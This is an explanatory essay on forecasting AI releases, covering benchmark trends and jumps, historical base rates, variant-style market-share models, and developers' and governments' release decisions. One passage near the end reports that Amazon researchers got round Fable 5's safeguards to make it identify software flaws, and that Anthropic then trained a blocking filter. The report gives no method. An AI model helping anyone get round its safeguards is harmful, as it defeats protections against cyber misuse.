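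The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same jump twice. A line fitted through a period that contained two six-point jumps already includes them in its slope. They would account for 3.4 of its 15 points a year, leaving an underlying trend of 11.6 points a year. Six months of that trend plus a 25% chance of another six-point jump gives an average gain of 7.3 points, almost the same as the 7.5 points from the plain trend. Allowing for jumps without double counting therefore mainly changes the shape of the forecast and barely moves its average.

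Many forecasters therefore describe the outcomes separately and give each a probability. The table shows the two cases above and a third, a lasting change in slope, in which the pace doubles to 30 points a year.

| Scenario | Gain after six months | Gain after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 7.5 | 15 |
| One jump of 6 points, early on | 13.5 | 21 |
| Pace doubles | 15 | 30 |

After six months, the forecasts that assume a jump and a faster pace differ by only 1.5 points, well within the error of the index. After a year, they differ by nine points. A forecaster who sees a surprisingly good model can therefore raise the next forecast with some confidence, but should be much less sure about the one after it.

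Forecasting AI Futures said Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, but also calculated what would follow if the faster pace continued, which the author didn't consider likely. If the time horizon doubled every month from an estimated 87 hours, then by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person more than five working years.

Computer simulations allow a more systematic version. Lifland and colleagues generated many possible futures with their model and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress about 1.7 times by November 2026. In half of these, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. Their simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027. The February date is only as reliable as the few simulations they kept, which came from a model that had given the present situation a very low probability.

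### A forecast of OpenAI's next step change

In November 2026, FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, asked when OpenAI would release a model "widely regarded as a 'step change'". To qualify, the model has to lead on more than half of the major benchmarks at the same time, for at least four weeks after release. Because this measures the model's lead over its rivals, a model could qualify with a modest gain if rivals had not improved. It could also make a huge jump in capability and still fail to qualify because a rival released an equally good model two weeks later.

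FutureSearch gave a 10% chance that a model would qualify by 15 January 2027 and a 25% chance by 15 June 2027, with a median date of 31 March 2028. It gave a one-in-four chance that no model would qualify by the end of 2030, and its 90th percentile was "never". The 25% for June resembles the jump-rate figure above only by coincidence, since one concerns lead and the other level.

The early part of the forecast depends on strong models that OpenAI had not yet released. FutureSearch expected a GPT-6.2-class model soon and thought it might benefit from a lull in rival releases over the holidays. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, but a model qualifies only after leading for four weeks.

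The four-week condition pushes the later dates back so far because, according to FutureSearch, rivals release models every two to six weeks. If rival releases came at random, once every four weeks on average, the chance of getting through four weeks without one would be 37%. Many of those releases would not cost the leading model its majority, but a narrow majority is easy to lose. A model that leads on six of ten benchmarks fails the condition as soon as a rival overtakes it on one of them, even if it still has the best average score. FutureSearch also describes Anthropic as ahead in coding and agentic work, Google in automation and OpenAI in mathematics, so OpenAI would have to take and keep the lead in some of the areas where its rivals are strongest.

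A four-week lead on a single index isn't unusual. The median lead on the ECI since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. The condition is hard to meet because the lead must be both broad and lasting, and it stays hard as models improve because rivals improve too. A failed attempt therefore doesn't make the next one much more likely to succeed, which is why FutureSearch's forecast has such a long tail. The question also doesn't define "major benchmarks", and the condition is so narrow that the choice of benchmarks could decide the result.

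### How often other technologies have jumped

Three and a half years of AI releases is a very short record, so some forecasters look to the history of technology for a base rate of sudden jumps. Their main source is *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts that covers 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. For each large advance, the researchers extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the advance equaled. They called a jump "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

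| Size of jump | Past trend | Events |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 years of progress | Clear | 10 |
| 10 to 100 years | Clear | 5 |
| At least 10 years, often over 100 | Unclear | 48 |

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. A step change can mean a jump in level, a long lead or faster progress afterwards, and these don't always occur together. The steamship Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years, but progress was no faster afterwards. The first of the cuprates, a family of superconducting ceramics, hardly beat the previous temperature record in 1986, but related materials had quadrupled that record by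 1988.

Some jumps were predictable. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so Grace argues that an observer could have foreseen that weapons delivery would suddenly get much faster once rockets had the range. This is encouraging for forecasters who look for causes, because a forecast that assumed jumps happen randomly at a constant rate would have missed this one.

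The count of "ten in 37" doesn't translate directly into a probability, such as the chance of a jump in any given year, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, several of the ten largest came from the same few trends, and the trends span centuries. The results also depend on judgement. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if ship sizes were already following a steeper curve. A LessWrong discussion, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, shows the same problem with nuclear weapons. One participant counts the slow build-up of uranium and plutonium production as part of the progress, which makes the bomb less sudden. Another objects that any real jump can be made to disappear by choosing the measure and time window to suit a story.

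AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the history as a starting point and concludes that jumps worth more than ten years of progress are rare on measures people care about. It finds the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* sets out those arguments. One is that no earlier technology could improve itself. The other is that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees despite very similar DNA, which hints at a threshold in general intelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic give the first argument some support it lacked in 2020, but a doubling of pace is still far from the runaway improvement its proponents have in mind.

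The larger problem with using the AI Impacts count to forecast the next model is that it includes only very large jumps. The smallest is worth ten years of earlier progress, which at the frontier's present rate would be about 140 ECI points. When o1 came out, it was about eight points above the older trend line, or some 15 months ahead, and the six-point jump in the worked example is worth less than five months. None of the jumps that AI forecasters argue about would have been large enough to enter the study. Its low base rate is a reason to doubt forecasts of a decade's progress in one release, but it is almost no help in predicting whether the next model will be a few months ahead of schedule.

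## The view that models compete for share as virus variants do

Trend lines and jump rates can help forecast how capable the next model will be, but not how many people will use it. To forecast use, some forecasters borrow a method that epidemiologists apply to virus variants. When a new variant spreads faster than the old one, its share of infections rises along a predictable curve, and a few weeks of data can be enough to estimate when it will take over. Hansen (2022), in *Relative Contagiousness of Emerging Virus Variants*, derives the calculation for two variants and notes that it would also work for other competing objects.

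### How one competitor replaces another

Suppose an old model, O, has the market to itself until a new model, A, comes out. Each day O's use grows or shrinks by some factor, which may change with weekends, holidays or the general popularity of AI. The same conditions affect A, but A does slightly better, so its use changes by O's factor times a constant, γ. Dividing A's use by O's cancels the changing factor, and the ratio between them simply grows γ-fold every day. On a log scale this is a straight line:

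ln(A / O) on day t = ln(A / O) on day 0 + g × t

The slope g, which is the log of γ, is A's growth advantage. Converting the ratio into A's share, s, gives

s(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀) / s₀) × e^(−gt))

where s₀ is A's share on day 0. This traces an S-curve. A gains share slowly at first because few people use it, fastest when it has half the market, and slowly again at the end because O has few users left to lose.

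If A starts at 1% with a growth advantage g of 0.1 a day, the ratio of its share to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and doubles about once a week. A reaches 50% on day 46 and 80% on day 60. The forecast is very sensitive to g. A would have 55% on day 60 if g were 0.08 and 93% if it were 0.12.

The forecaster doesn't need to know total use, because only the ratio between the two models' use matters. Hansen points out that the estimate for a virus doesn't depend on how many people catch it or get tested, as long as testing doesn't favour one variant. For AI models, the usage data would have to cover both models equally well.

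Hansen applied the method to Denmark, which tested heavily and identified the variant in an unusually large fraction of cases. The Alpha variant rose from 0.3% of those cases in mid-November 2020 to 92% in mid-March 2021, and the ratio of Alpha cases to cases of older variants grew by a factor of about 1.86 each week. At that rate, a new variant goes from one case in 1,000 to one in 100 in four weeks, to one in ten in another four, and to more than half of all cases four weeks after that, so its early growth looks deceptively slow.

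Two early observations would have been enough to forecast the Alpha variant's share fairly well. Alpha had 3.8% in the first week of 2021 and 29.7% in the fifth. A straight line through those two shares on the log-odds scale gives 89% for the tenth week, close to the actual 92%. The same method worked less well for Delta that summer. A line through Delta's shares of 0.8% in week 22 and 6.7% in week 24 gives 39% for week 26, but the actual share was 64%.

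The growth advantage can also differ between places. Hansen's estimate for Delta over Alpha in Denmark works out at 0.165 a day, but *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (Valaška and Boďová, 2026) puts it at 0.107 in the United Kingdom. Delta's share would rise from 10% to 90% in 27 days at the Danish rate and 41 days at the British rate. Similarly, one AI model's growth advantage over another among programmers, for example, might not hold among other users.

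### Technologies and product generations

Half a century earlier, Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, used the same curve for technologies. They assumed that a new technology meets the same need as the old one, that it goes on to replace it completely, and that the rate of replacement is proportional to the amount of the old technology still left:

ds/dt = g × s × (1 − s)

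Solving this equation gives the S-curve above. Fisher and Pry found that the curve fitted many kinds of past substitutions very well. But fitting a completed substitution is easier than forecasting one in progress, because a new product can stall after a good start.

AI models often don't have time to finish replacing their predecessors before something newer comes out. Norton and Bass (1987) developed a model for product generations that overlap in this way. It also lets each generation enlarge the market, whereas Fisher and Pry's curve only describes how competitors divide it. For two generations,

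users of the first = m₁ × F(t) × (1 − F(t − τ))

users of the second = F(t − τ) × (m₂ + m₁ × F(t))

Here m₁ is the number of potential users of the first generation, m₂ is the number of extra people whom only the second can attract, and τ is the second generation's release date. F is the fraction of its potential users that a generation has reached after a given time.

Suppose the first generation has reached all 100 of its potential users, and the second, which can attract 60 more, is halfway through its rise. The first now has 50 users and the second has 80, of whom 50 switched from the first and 30 are new to the market. A forecaster who looked only at shares would see the first generation fall from 100% to 38% and might overestimate how many users it had lost.

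Norton and Bass used the same F for every generation. This lets a forecaster predict the rise of a product that has no users yet, given its release date and the size of its market. But it is a strong assumption. Lyneis (1993), in *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion*, notes that how quickly and how widely a product is accepted depends on many things, including price, performance and marketing, all of which can change between generations.

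### When a third competitor arrives

The two-competitor formula extends easily to any number of competitors:

share of competitor i on day t = e^(aᵢ + gᵢt) / (sum of e^(aⱼ + gⱼt) over all competitors j)

The forecaster picks one competitor as a reference and sets its a and g to zero. For each of the others, a is the log of the ratio of its starting share to the reference's, and g is its growth advantage over the reference. Multinomial logistic regression estimates these numbers from counts, giving more weight to days with more data. If the advantages change over time, the sum of the daily advantages replaces g × t, as in *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth*.

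With more than two competitors, a model can stop gaining share even if it has an advantage over the old leader. It gains share only while its g is above the market's share-weighted average. Suppose a third model, B, joins the earlier example on day 30 with a 1% share, taken proportionally from A and O. B has an advantage of 0.2 a day over O.

| Day | A's share without B | A's share with B | B's share | O's share |
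|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| 46 | 50% | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| 60 | 80% | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| 90 | 99% | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

A's share peaks at 48% on day 52, when the market's average advantage reaches 0.1. On day 60, A has about half the share originally forecast, even though the forecaster estimated its growth advantage correctly. Its share is still four times O's, exactly as forecast, because B did not change that ratio.

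More data from the first 29 days wouldn't have helped, because B had no users yet. The method can forecast competition between models already in use, but not the arrival of a new one. This matters a lot for AI because record-setting models on the ECI have arrived about 53 days apart. If they came at random at that rate, there would be a 68% chance of at least one during a 60-day forecast. Not every record-setter wins many users, but a share forecast for more than a few weeks ahead has to allow for one that does.

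### How well variant forecasts have performed

The most thorough tests of the method have been on SARS-CoV-2. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford, 2024) reconstructed the data that eight countries had on 24 dates in 2022 and forecast each variant's share 30 days ahead. With multinomial logistic regression, the median error was between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the country. The mean error was much larger, between 5.8 and 12 points, because most forecasts were nearly right and a few were badly wrong.

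The method clearly beat a forecast that shares would stay the same. In the United States, its mean error was 6.3 points, compared with 13.1 for that forecast. More complicated models, some of which used case numbers or let growth advantages change over time, did about as well as the method.

Forecasts of new variants were less reliable. Estimates of a variant's growth advantage often changed sharply during its first one to three weeks, when a forecast would be most useful. The models' forecast ranges were also too narrow. In the countries with the most data, ranges meant to contain 95% of later observations contained fewer than half. Abousamra and colleagues suggest that the counts were noisier than the models allowed for and that growth advantages changed as the variants evolved.

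The method needs only a modest amount of data. In tests on subsets of the British and Danish data, accuracy stopped improving at about 1,000 sequenced samples a week, and 200 a week gave most of the benefit. A large AI platform handles far more requests than that, so AI forecasters will probably find it harder to get data that represent the whole market than to get enough data.

Researchers have also tested forecasts made in real time. Since October 2024, teams have sent the US Variant Nowcast Hub weekly estimates of the shares of up to nine common variants and a combined "other" category. The estimates cover every state for each day from 31 days before submission to 10 days after it. Past days need estimating because laboratory results often arrive weeks late.

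In *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) scored five models from the Hub's first season, which ran until June 2025. They waited 90 days for late results and left out days with early results, so that teams couldn't score well by copying noisy counts. They scored single best estimates with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, and full ranges of outcomes with the energy score, which also penalises forecasts for being too vague or too confident. Lower scores are better on both measures.

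The models hardly improved on the Hub's baseline. Outside California, the best one had a Brier score 0.3% worse than the baseline's and an energy score 1% better. Two models that covered only California beat the baseline by 1–2% on the Brier score, perhaps because they had more local data and got it sooner. A neural network from Los Alamos National Laboratory did consistently worse outside California, possibly because its designers built it for longer forecasts.

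This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the baseline was itself a multinomial logistic regression that combined data from the whole country and gave every state the same forecast. So the simplest version of the method was hard to beat when data were scarce. The evaluation doesn't show how much better this baseline was than assuming no change. The researchers left out that comparison because they expected a no-change forecast to do so badly on sparse data that the scores would be hard to interpret.

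More detailed models did better in a test on older, richer data. In *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) compared 12 model versions with a similar national baseline on 106 weekly dates between August 2022 and August 2024. Each version let growth advantages differ between states but pulled them towards a common average, so that estimates for states with little data also drew on data from the others. The table shows three of the 12.

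| Model | How log ratios change over time | Mean energy score | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National baseline | Straight line | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| Best on Brier score | Straight line | 2.19 | 0.261 |
| Best on energy score | Curve | 2.00 | 0.264 |
| Worst on both | Curve | 3.05 | 0.275 |

The other 11 versions beat the baseline on both scores, with the largest gains in states with more data. American laboratories reported about 2,900 sequences a day in 2022 but 265 in 2024, which probably explains why local detail helped in this test but barely helped in the Hub's first season. The table also suggests that a constant growth advantage is good enough for a single best estimate. Letting it change over time can give better ranges, but only if the model limits the extra flexibility.

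Both evaluations tested forecasts of at most 10 days and covered only variants already common enough to be on that week's list. When variant 25A was spreading in early 2025, the Hub's models did worst at the start and improved as it became common. These results support short-term forecasts of share among established competitors much more than forecasts for the next quarter.

### How reporting delays distort the estimate

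Late results can make a steady rise look like a surge. In the data available on 19 February 2025, variant 25A's share in the United States outside California jumped from below 25% to 50% in the latest week. Once the missing results came in, the rise looked much more gradual. California's latest week contained only one sequenced sample, so every variant but one seemed to vanish.

Even after late results are in, infections with one variant may take longer to show up in the data than infections with another, for example because people develop symptoms later. If each variant grows at a constant rate, this difference doesn't change the estimated growth advantage. Delaying an exponential curve by d days only multiplies it by a constant, e^(−rd), where r is its growth rate, so the line on the log scale moves up or down but keeps its slope.

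Real growth rates change, however, as people become immune or alter their behaviour. With delays of d₁ for the old variant and d₂ for the new one, the slope in the data on day t is

r₂(t − d₂) − r₁(t − d₁)

This compares the two variants' growth rates on different days. If growth is slowing for both and the new variant has the longer delay, the calculation uses the new variant's rate from an earlier day, when it was growing faster, and so overstates its advantage.

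Valaška and Boďová simulated this effect. In one case the estimated advantage was 31% too high, even though the data fell almost perfectly on a straight line (R² = 0.9999). Errors in the other cases from their basic model ranged from −47% to +61%, although in some of them the line fitted visibly worse. The researchers chose the simulations to show how the bias arises and didn't match them to real delays, so these errors aren't estimates of its usual size.

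Even so, in the example of models A and O, an error of 31% would move the day A reaches a 50% share from day 46 to day 35 and raise its forecast share on day 60 from 80% to 96%. AI usage data could have the same fault if, for instance, business use appeared in the figures later than consumer use and one model had far more business customers.

### Planning for a variant that doesn't exist yet

Epidemiologists who needed to look months ahead had to account for new variants. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which American researchers set up in December 2020, did this by projecting what would happen under stated assumptions. In most rounds, the organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and a variant's transmissibility, and set a high and a low value for each. Between four and nine teams then modelled the four combinations for the next 12 to 52 weeks.

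At first the scenarios included only known variants. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that unanticipated variants overturned the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds, after an average of 22 weeks. The Hub took about five weeks to turn assumptions into published projections, and it abandoned one round when the Omicron variant appeared during that time.

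From early 2022, the organisers included a hypothetical variant among the uncertain factors. They specified only the features that the models needed, mainly when it would arrive and how well it would evade existing immunity, and didn't try to predict its mutations. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14 (July 19, 2022)* (2022) describes one set of projections, which assumed that a variant with moderate immune escape would arise in May 2022. Later projections no longer assumed the arrival of a single variant. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* describes scenarios for 2023 to 2025 in which the virus escaped either 20% or 50% of immunity each year, whichever variants were responsible.

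Projections from the first round with an invented variant performed badly, mainly because the teams' models differed on how fast immunity would fade. In the next three rounds, the teams anticipated further waves and their rough size, but were less accurate about their timing. Howerton and colleagues treated the assumptions in all four rounds as valid throughout, but they had no data to check the invented variants against real ones. Some of the apparent improvement over the earlier rounds may therefore come from assumptions that were harder to prove wrong.

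The same approach would work for AI models. A forecaster who expects a model like B but doesn't know its release date can calculate A's share on day 60 for several dates. That share is 4% if B enters on day 15, 41% if it enters on day 30, and 75% if it enters on day 45. Moving B's release by two weeks changes the result more than a fairly large error in A's growth advantage would. To produce a forecast, the forecaster also has to estimate how likely each scenario is, which the Scenario Modeling Hub did not do for its scenarios.

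### A fitness formula for open-weight models

Another way to allow for unknown rivals is to assume that interest in every model eventually fades. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) made this assumption about models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. They measured a model's adoption by the number of its fine-tuned versions, which are copies that other people have trained further. Of the 4,121 base models, 52 accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions.

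Their formula comes from a model that Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) devised for citations of scientific papers:

c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tuned versions t months after release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The constant m only sets the scale, and the researchers fixed it at 1. The other three numbers differ from model to model:

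- Immediacy, μ, determines how soon adoption peaks. A lower value means an earlier peak.
- Longevity, σ, determines how slowly interest fades. A higher value means a longer tail.
- Relative fitness, λ, determines how attractive the model is overall. The total approaches e^λ − 1 in the long run.

For example, a model with a relative fitness of 7, an immediacy of 1.1 and a longevity of 1 would have about 32 fine-tuned versions after three months, 610 after a year and 1,100 eventually.

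Despite the name "relative fitness", the formula has no term for competitors. Bhandari and colleagues partly attribute the slowdown in a model's downloads to better rivals, but the predicted curve is the same whether or not a strong rival arrives next week. The formula forecasts one model's total. To forecast shares, one would have to run it for every model and add up the results.

The researchers conclude that it fits most models reasonably well and that a minority have extreme values. Their estimates for the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions are less encouraging.

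| Estimated relative fitness | Number of models | Eventual total it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 13.5 | 11 | 9,000 to 700,000 |
| 14 to 69 | 19 | More than a million |
| Above 30,000 | 10 | Impossibly large |
| The formula did not fit | 10 | – |

Even some of the less extreme values make no sense as forecasts. Alibaba's small Qwen1.5-0.5B has a relative fitness of 21.2, which implies 1.7 billion fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3 has an estimated relative fitness of 528,071, which implies a number of fine-tuned versions with more than 229,000 digits. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has an immediacy of 142, which would put the midpoint of its curve far beyond the present age of the universe.

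A curve can fit the data closely and still have absurd parameters, because early data cover only the rising part, and many combinations of a high ceiling and a slow approach fit that part almost equally well. The replacement curve for variants has less of this problem because a share can't go above 100%, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the ceiling.

The formula failed outright for ten models, which were versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failures to irregular growth. But all ten models came out between July and September 2024 and were among the newest in the table, so short records may also have contributed. Forecasters would most want to predict the future adoption of recent models like these.

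Downloads were harder to fit because the researchers' records began in September 2024, after many of the models had come out. For DeepSeek-R1, a newer model, the researchers used 20 days of downloads to forecast a total of 1.3 billion within 75 days.

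## The view that releases are decisions made by developers and governments

The methods for forecasting share need a release date for each new rival. A fourth group of forecasters tries to predict those dates by studying the people who set them. A developer with a finished model decides whether to sell it, who can use it, which abilities to restrict and when to launch, and a government can sometimes overrule those decisions. These forecasters therefore look for evidence of what each developer intends, what is holding it back and what it expects its rivals to do.

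OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows why such evidence can matter. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then paused non-core projects, and the company rushed to release GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A forecaster who knew only the average gap between OpenAI's releases could not have predicted that competition from Google would bring this one forward.

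### The steps before a release

Training ends when the developer thinks a version is good enough to release, but the developer can change its mind. In September 2026 OpenAI called off the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It intended to train the same base model further and use it for later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

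Safety tests can take weeks or months. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. These tests increasingly overlap with training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now requires evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, so a bad result can delay a model long before it is finished.

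The developer also needs enough computing power to serve the model to customers, and safety measures use some of it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A developer with limited capacity can let customers in gradually. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to business customers and people on its $100 and $200 monthly plans before those paying $20 (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Hall doesn't say whether capacity was the reason.

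Developers can choose many levels of access between secret and fully open. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, from a version with 124 million parameters in February to one with 774 million in August, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). After that, developers restricted access to their language models more often, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found. Even an open-weight model can have several release dates. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and made it available through its own service on 16 July 2026, then published the weights 11 days later. It recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore proposes recording four dates for every model: its announcement, access through the developer's service, publication of the weights and actual use by a given group.

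The last step is to choose a name and a release date, and rivals may influence the date. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) points out that on 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and OpenAI announced that Astra was coming, only a few hours apart. Outsiders can't tell whether the timing was deliberate.

### Using public traces of a coming release

Preparations for a launch often leave public traces. A model's name may appear in software or usage records while engineers prepare to serve it. FutureSearch's November forecast drew on a reported sighting of GPT-6.2 Astra in usage data from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI released the model within weeks. Developers also test models anonymously on Arena. In May 2024, a model labelled "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared there about a week before OpenAI released it as GPT-4o. Some traces are accidental,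 such as the leak of Anthropic's Mythos, which Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) dates to 26 March 2026, 12 days before the company announced the model.

Remarks by staff are more direct but not always reliable. In July 2025 OpenAI was about a week from launching an open-weight model when Altman postponed it and said he didn't know how long the extra safety tests would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than first planned, so it was also a mistake to infer a long delay from the lack of a new date.

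Developers issue deprecation notices to tell customers when an old model will stop working, which suggests that a replacement will be ready by then. According to Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were due to stop answering requests from other companies' software on 15 June 2026, six days after Fable 5's launch. But Anthropic already sold several newer models that customers could switch to, so the notice was weak evidence that it would soon release another.

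A trace is useful only if it improves on a forecast based on the ordinary pace of releases. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) calculated that, from a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait until the next release by any of the developers it covered was 10.3 days. A rumour that some developer will release a model within two weeks therefore adds very little, but a rumour about a particular company can add much more.

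For example, suppose OpenAI's releases come at random, 35 days apart on average. The chance of at least one in the next two weeks is 1 − e^(−14/35) = 33%. Suppose also that a new model name turns up in code before 80% of releases, but also in 20% of the two-week periods that end without one. Finding a name then multiplies the odds of a release by 80/20, or four:

odds = (0.33 / 0.67) × 4 = 1.97, a chance of 66%

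The 20% is harder to estimate, because people tend to remember the names that were followed by a launch and forget the ones that weren't.

### Releasing now or waiting

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model slightly better than anything on sale. Each can release its model now with a small lead, or spend six weeks improving it to get a larger one. A developer that waits risks the other releasing first and taking the customers. The table gives invented profits, with A's first in each pair.

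| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 7 | 8, 8 |

If B releases now, A should release too, since 4 is better than 3. If B waits, A should wait, since 8 is better than 7. A doesn't know what B will do, so let p be the chance that B waits. A's expected profits are

release now: 4 × (1 − p) + 7 × p = 4 + 3p

wait: 3 × (1 − p) + 8 × p = 3 + 5p

Waiting is better if p is more than one half. The same two companies with the same models could therefore both launch today or both launch in six weeks, depending on what each expects the other to do. This is the main reason to study rivals' plans as well as a developer's own.

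Small changes to the payoffs can change the answer. If a hasty release lowers the expected payoff by 0.5, perhaps because the developer might have to withdraw the model, A should wait whenever p is above one quarter. If waiting brings a smaller improvement, so that each developer earns only 6 when both wait, each should release now whatever the other does. Each then earns 4, less than if both had waited.

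Economists call a contest a preemption game when going first is an advantage and a war of attrition when going second is. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) notes that it is often unclear which kind a market will become. A company that goes second can learn from the first and may have lower costs, as in *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019). Among open-weight models, the evidence favours going first. *Racing to Release* (2026) found that modified versions of a base model got less recognition on Hugging Face if their makers took longer to release them or if many others came out at the same time. This is only a correlation, and it may not apply to large companies with established customers.

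Other models add an incentive to neglect safety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race between two developers, in which an unsafe developer advances 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 a round against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns 1.0 and 0.6 against the same rivals. Whoever is ahead at the end also wins a prize of 100. A developer's only reason to be careful is the private risk it builds up by being unsafe, so its behaviour depends heavily on how large it thinks that risk is.

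Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study when two rival firms will stop advancing a technology that could cause a disaster. If its rival's technology stays fixed, a firm gains from continuing as long as doing so raises its profits at a proportional rate higher than the hazard rate of disaster. Beyond that point, each firm would rather stop if the other stops too. Neither goes past that point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but both may continue until the disaster happens if the news travels slowly enough. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described a similar problem when both favoured slowing down if everyone else did. The theory concerns when firms stop development and doesn't predict release dates, but it suggests that a pause is more likely to influence rivals if they can verify it.

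### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing, to find and fix security flaws. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would first test new safeguards on an Opus model (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

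A forecaster extrapolating from trends could have allowed for a strong model that spring, but would have missed that hardly anybody could use it. Anthropic's statement gave a fair idea of what would follow. Opus 4.7 was released nine days after the statement, and Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for general use, nine weeks after it. But the statement gave no dates, and a forecaster who concluded from it that the public would wait a long time for a similar model would have been wrong.

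Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, calculated how long such a restriction should last. In their model, the developer gives a new model to defenders W weeks before attackers can get it, and chooses W to maximise

defenders' welfare − (cost of each week's delay × W)

Early access helps defenders because they need longer to write, test and install a fix than attackers need to exploit a flaw. In the researchers' model, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, far longer than the nine weeks that passed before Fable 5's release. The comparison is rough, because Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Anthropic still restricted the less guarded Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The 24-week figure also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix instead of two, the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves,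 and the model leaves out rival developers. Restricting access first was the best policy in at least 80% of their simulations, so the work is much stronger evidence for restricting access than for how long the restriction will last.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

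Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws, and that the government had learned of their report. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

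The trend predicted Fable 5's score almost exactly, but not the 19 days when nobody could use it. A forecaster studying Anthropic's intentions would probably not have predicted them either, because the company had tested the safeguards with the US government for weeks before the launch and the directive appears to have surprised it. Once the suspension began, decisions became better evidence than trends, because the approval on 26 June was a good sign that Fable 5 would soon follow.

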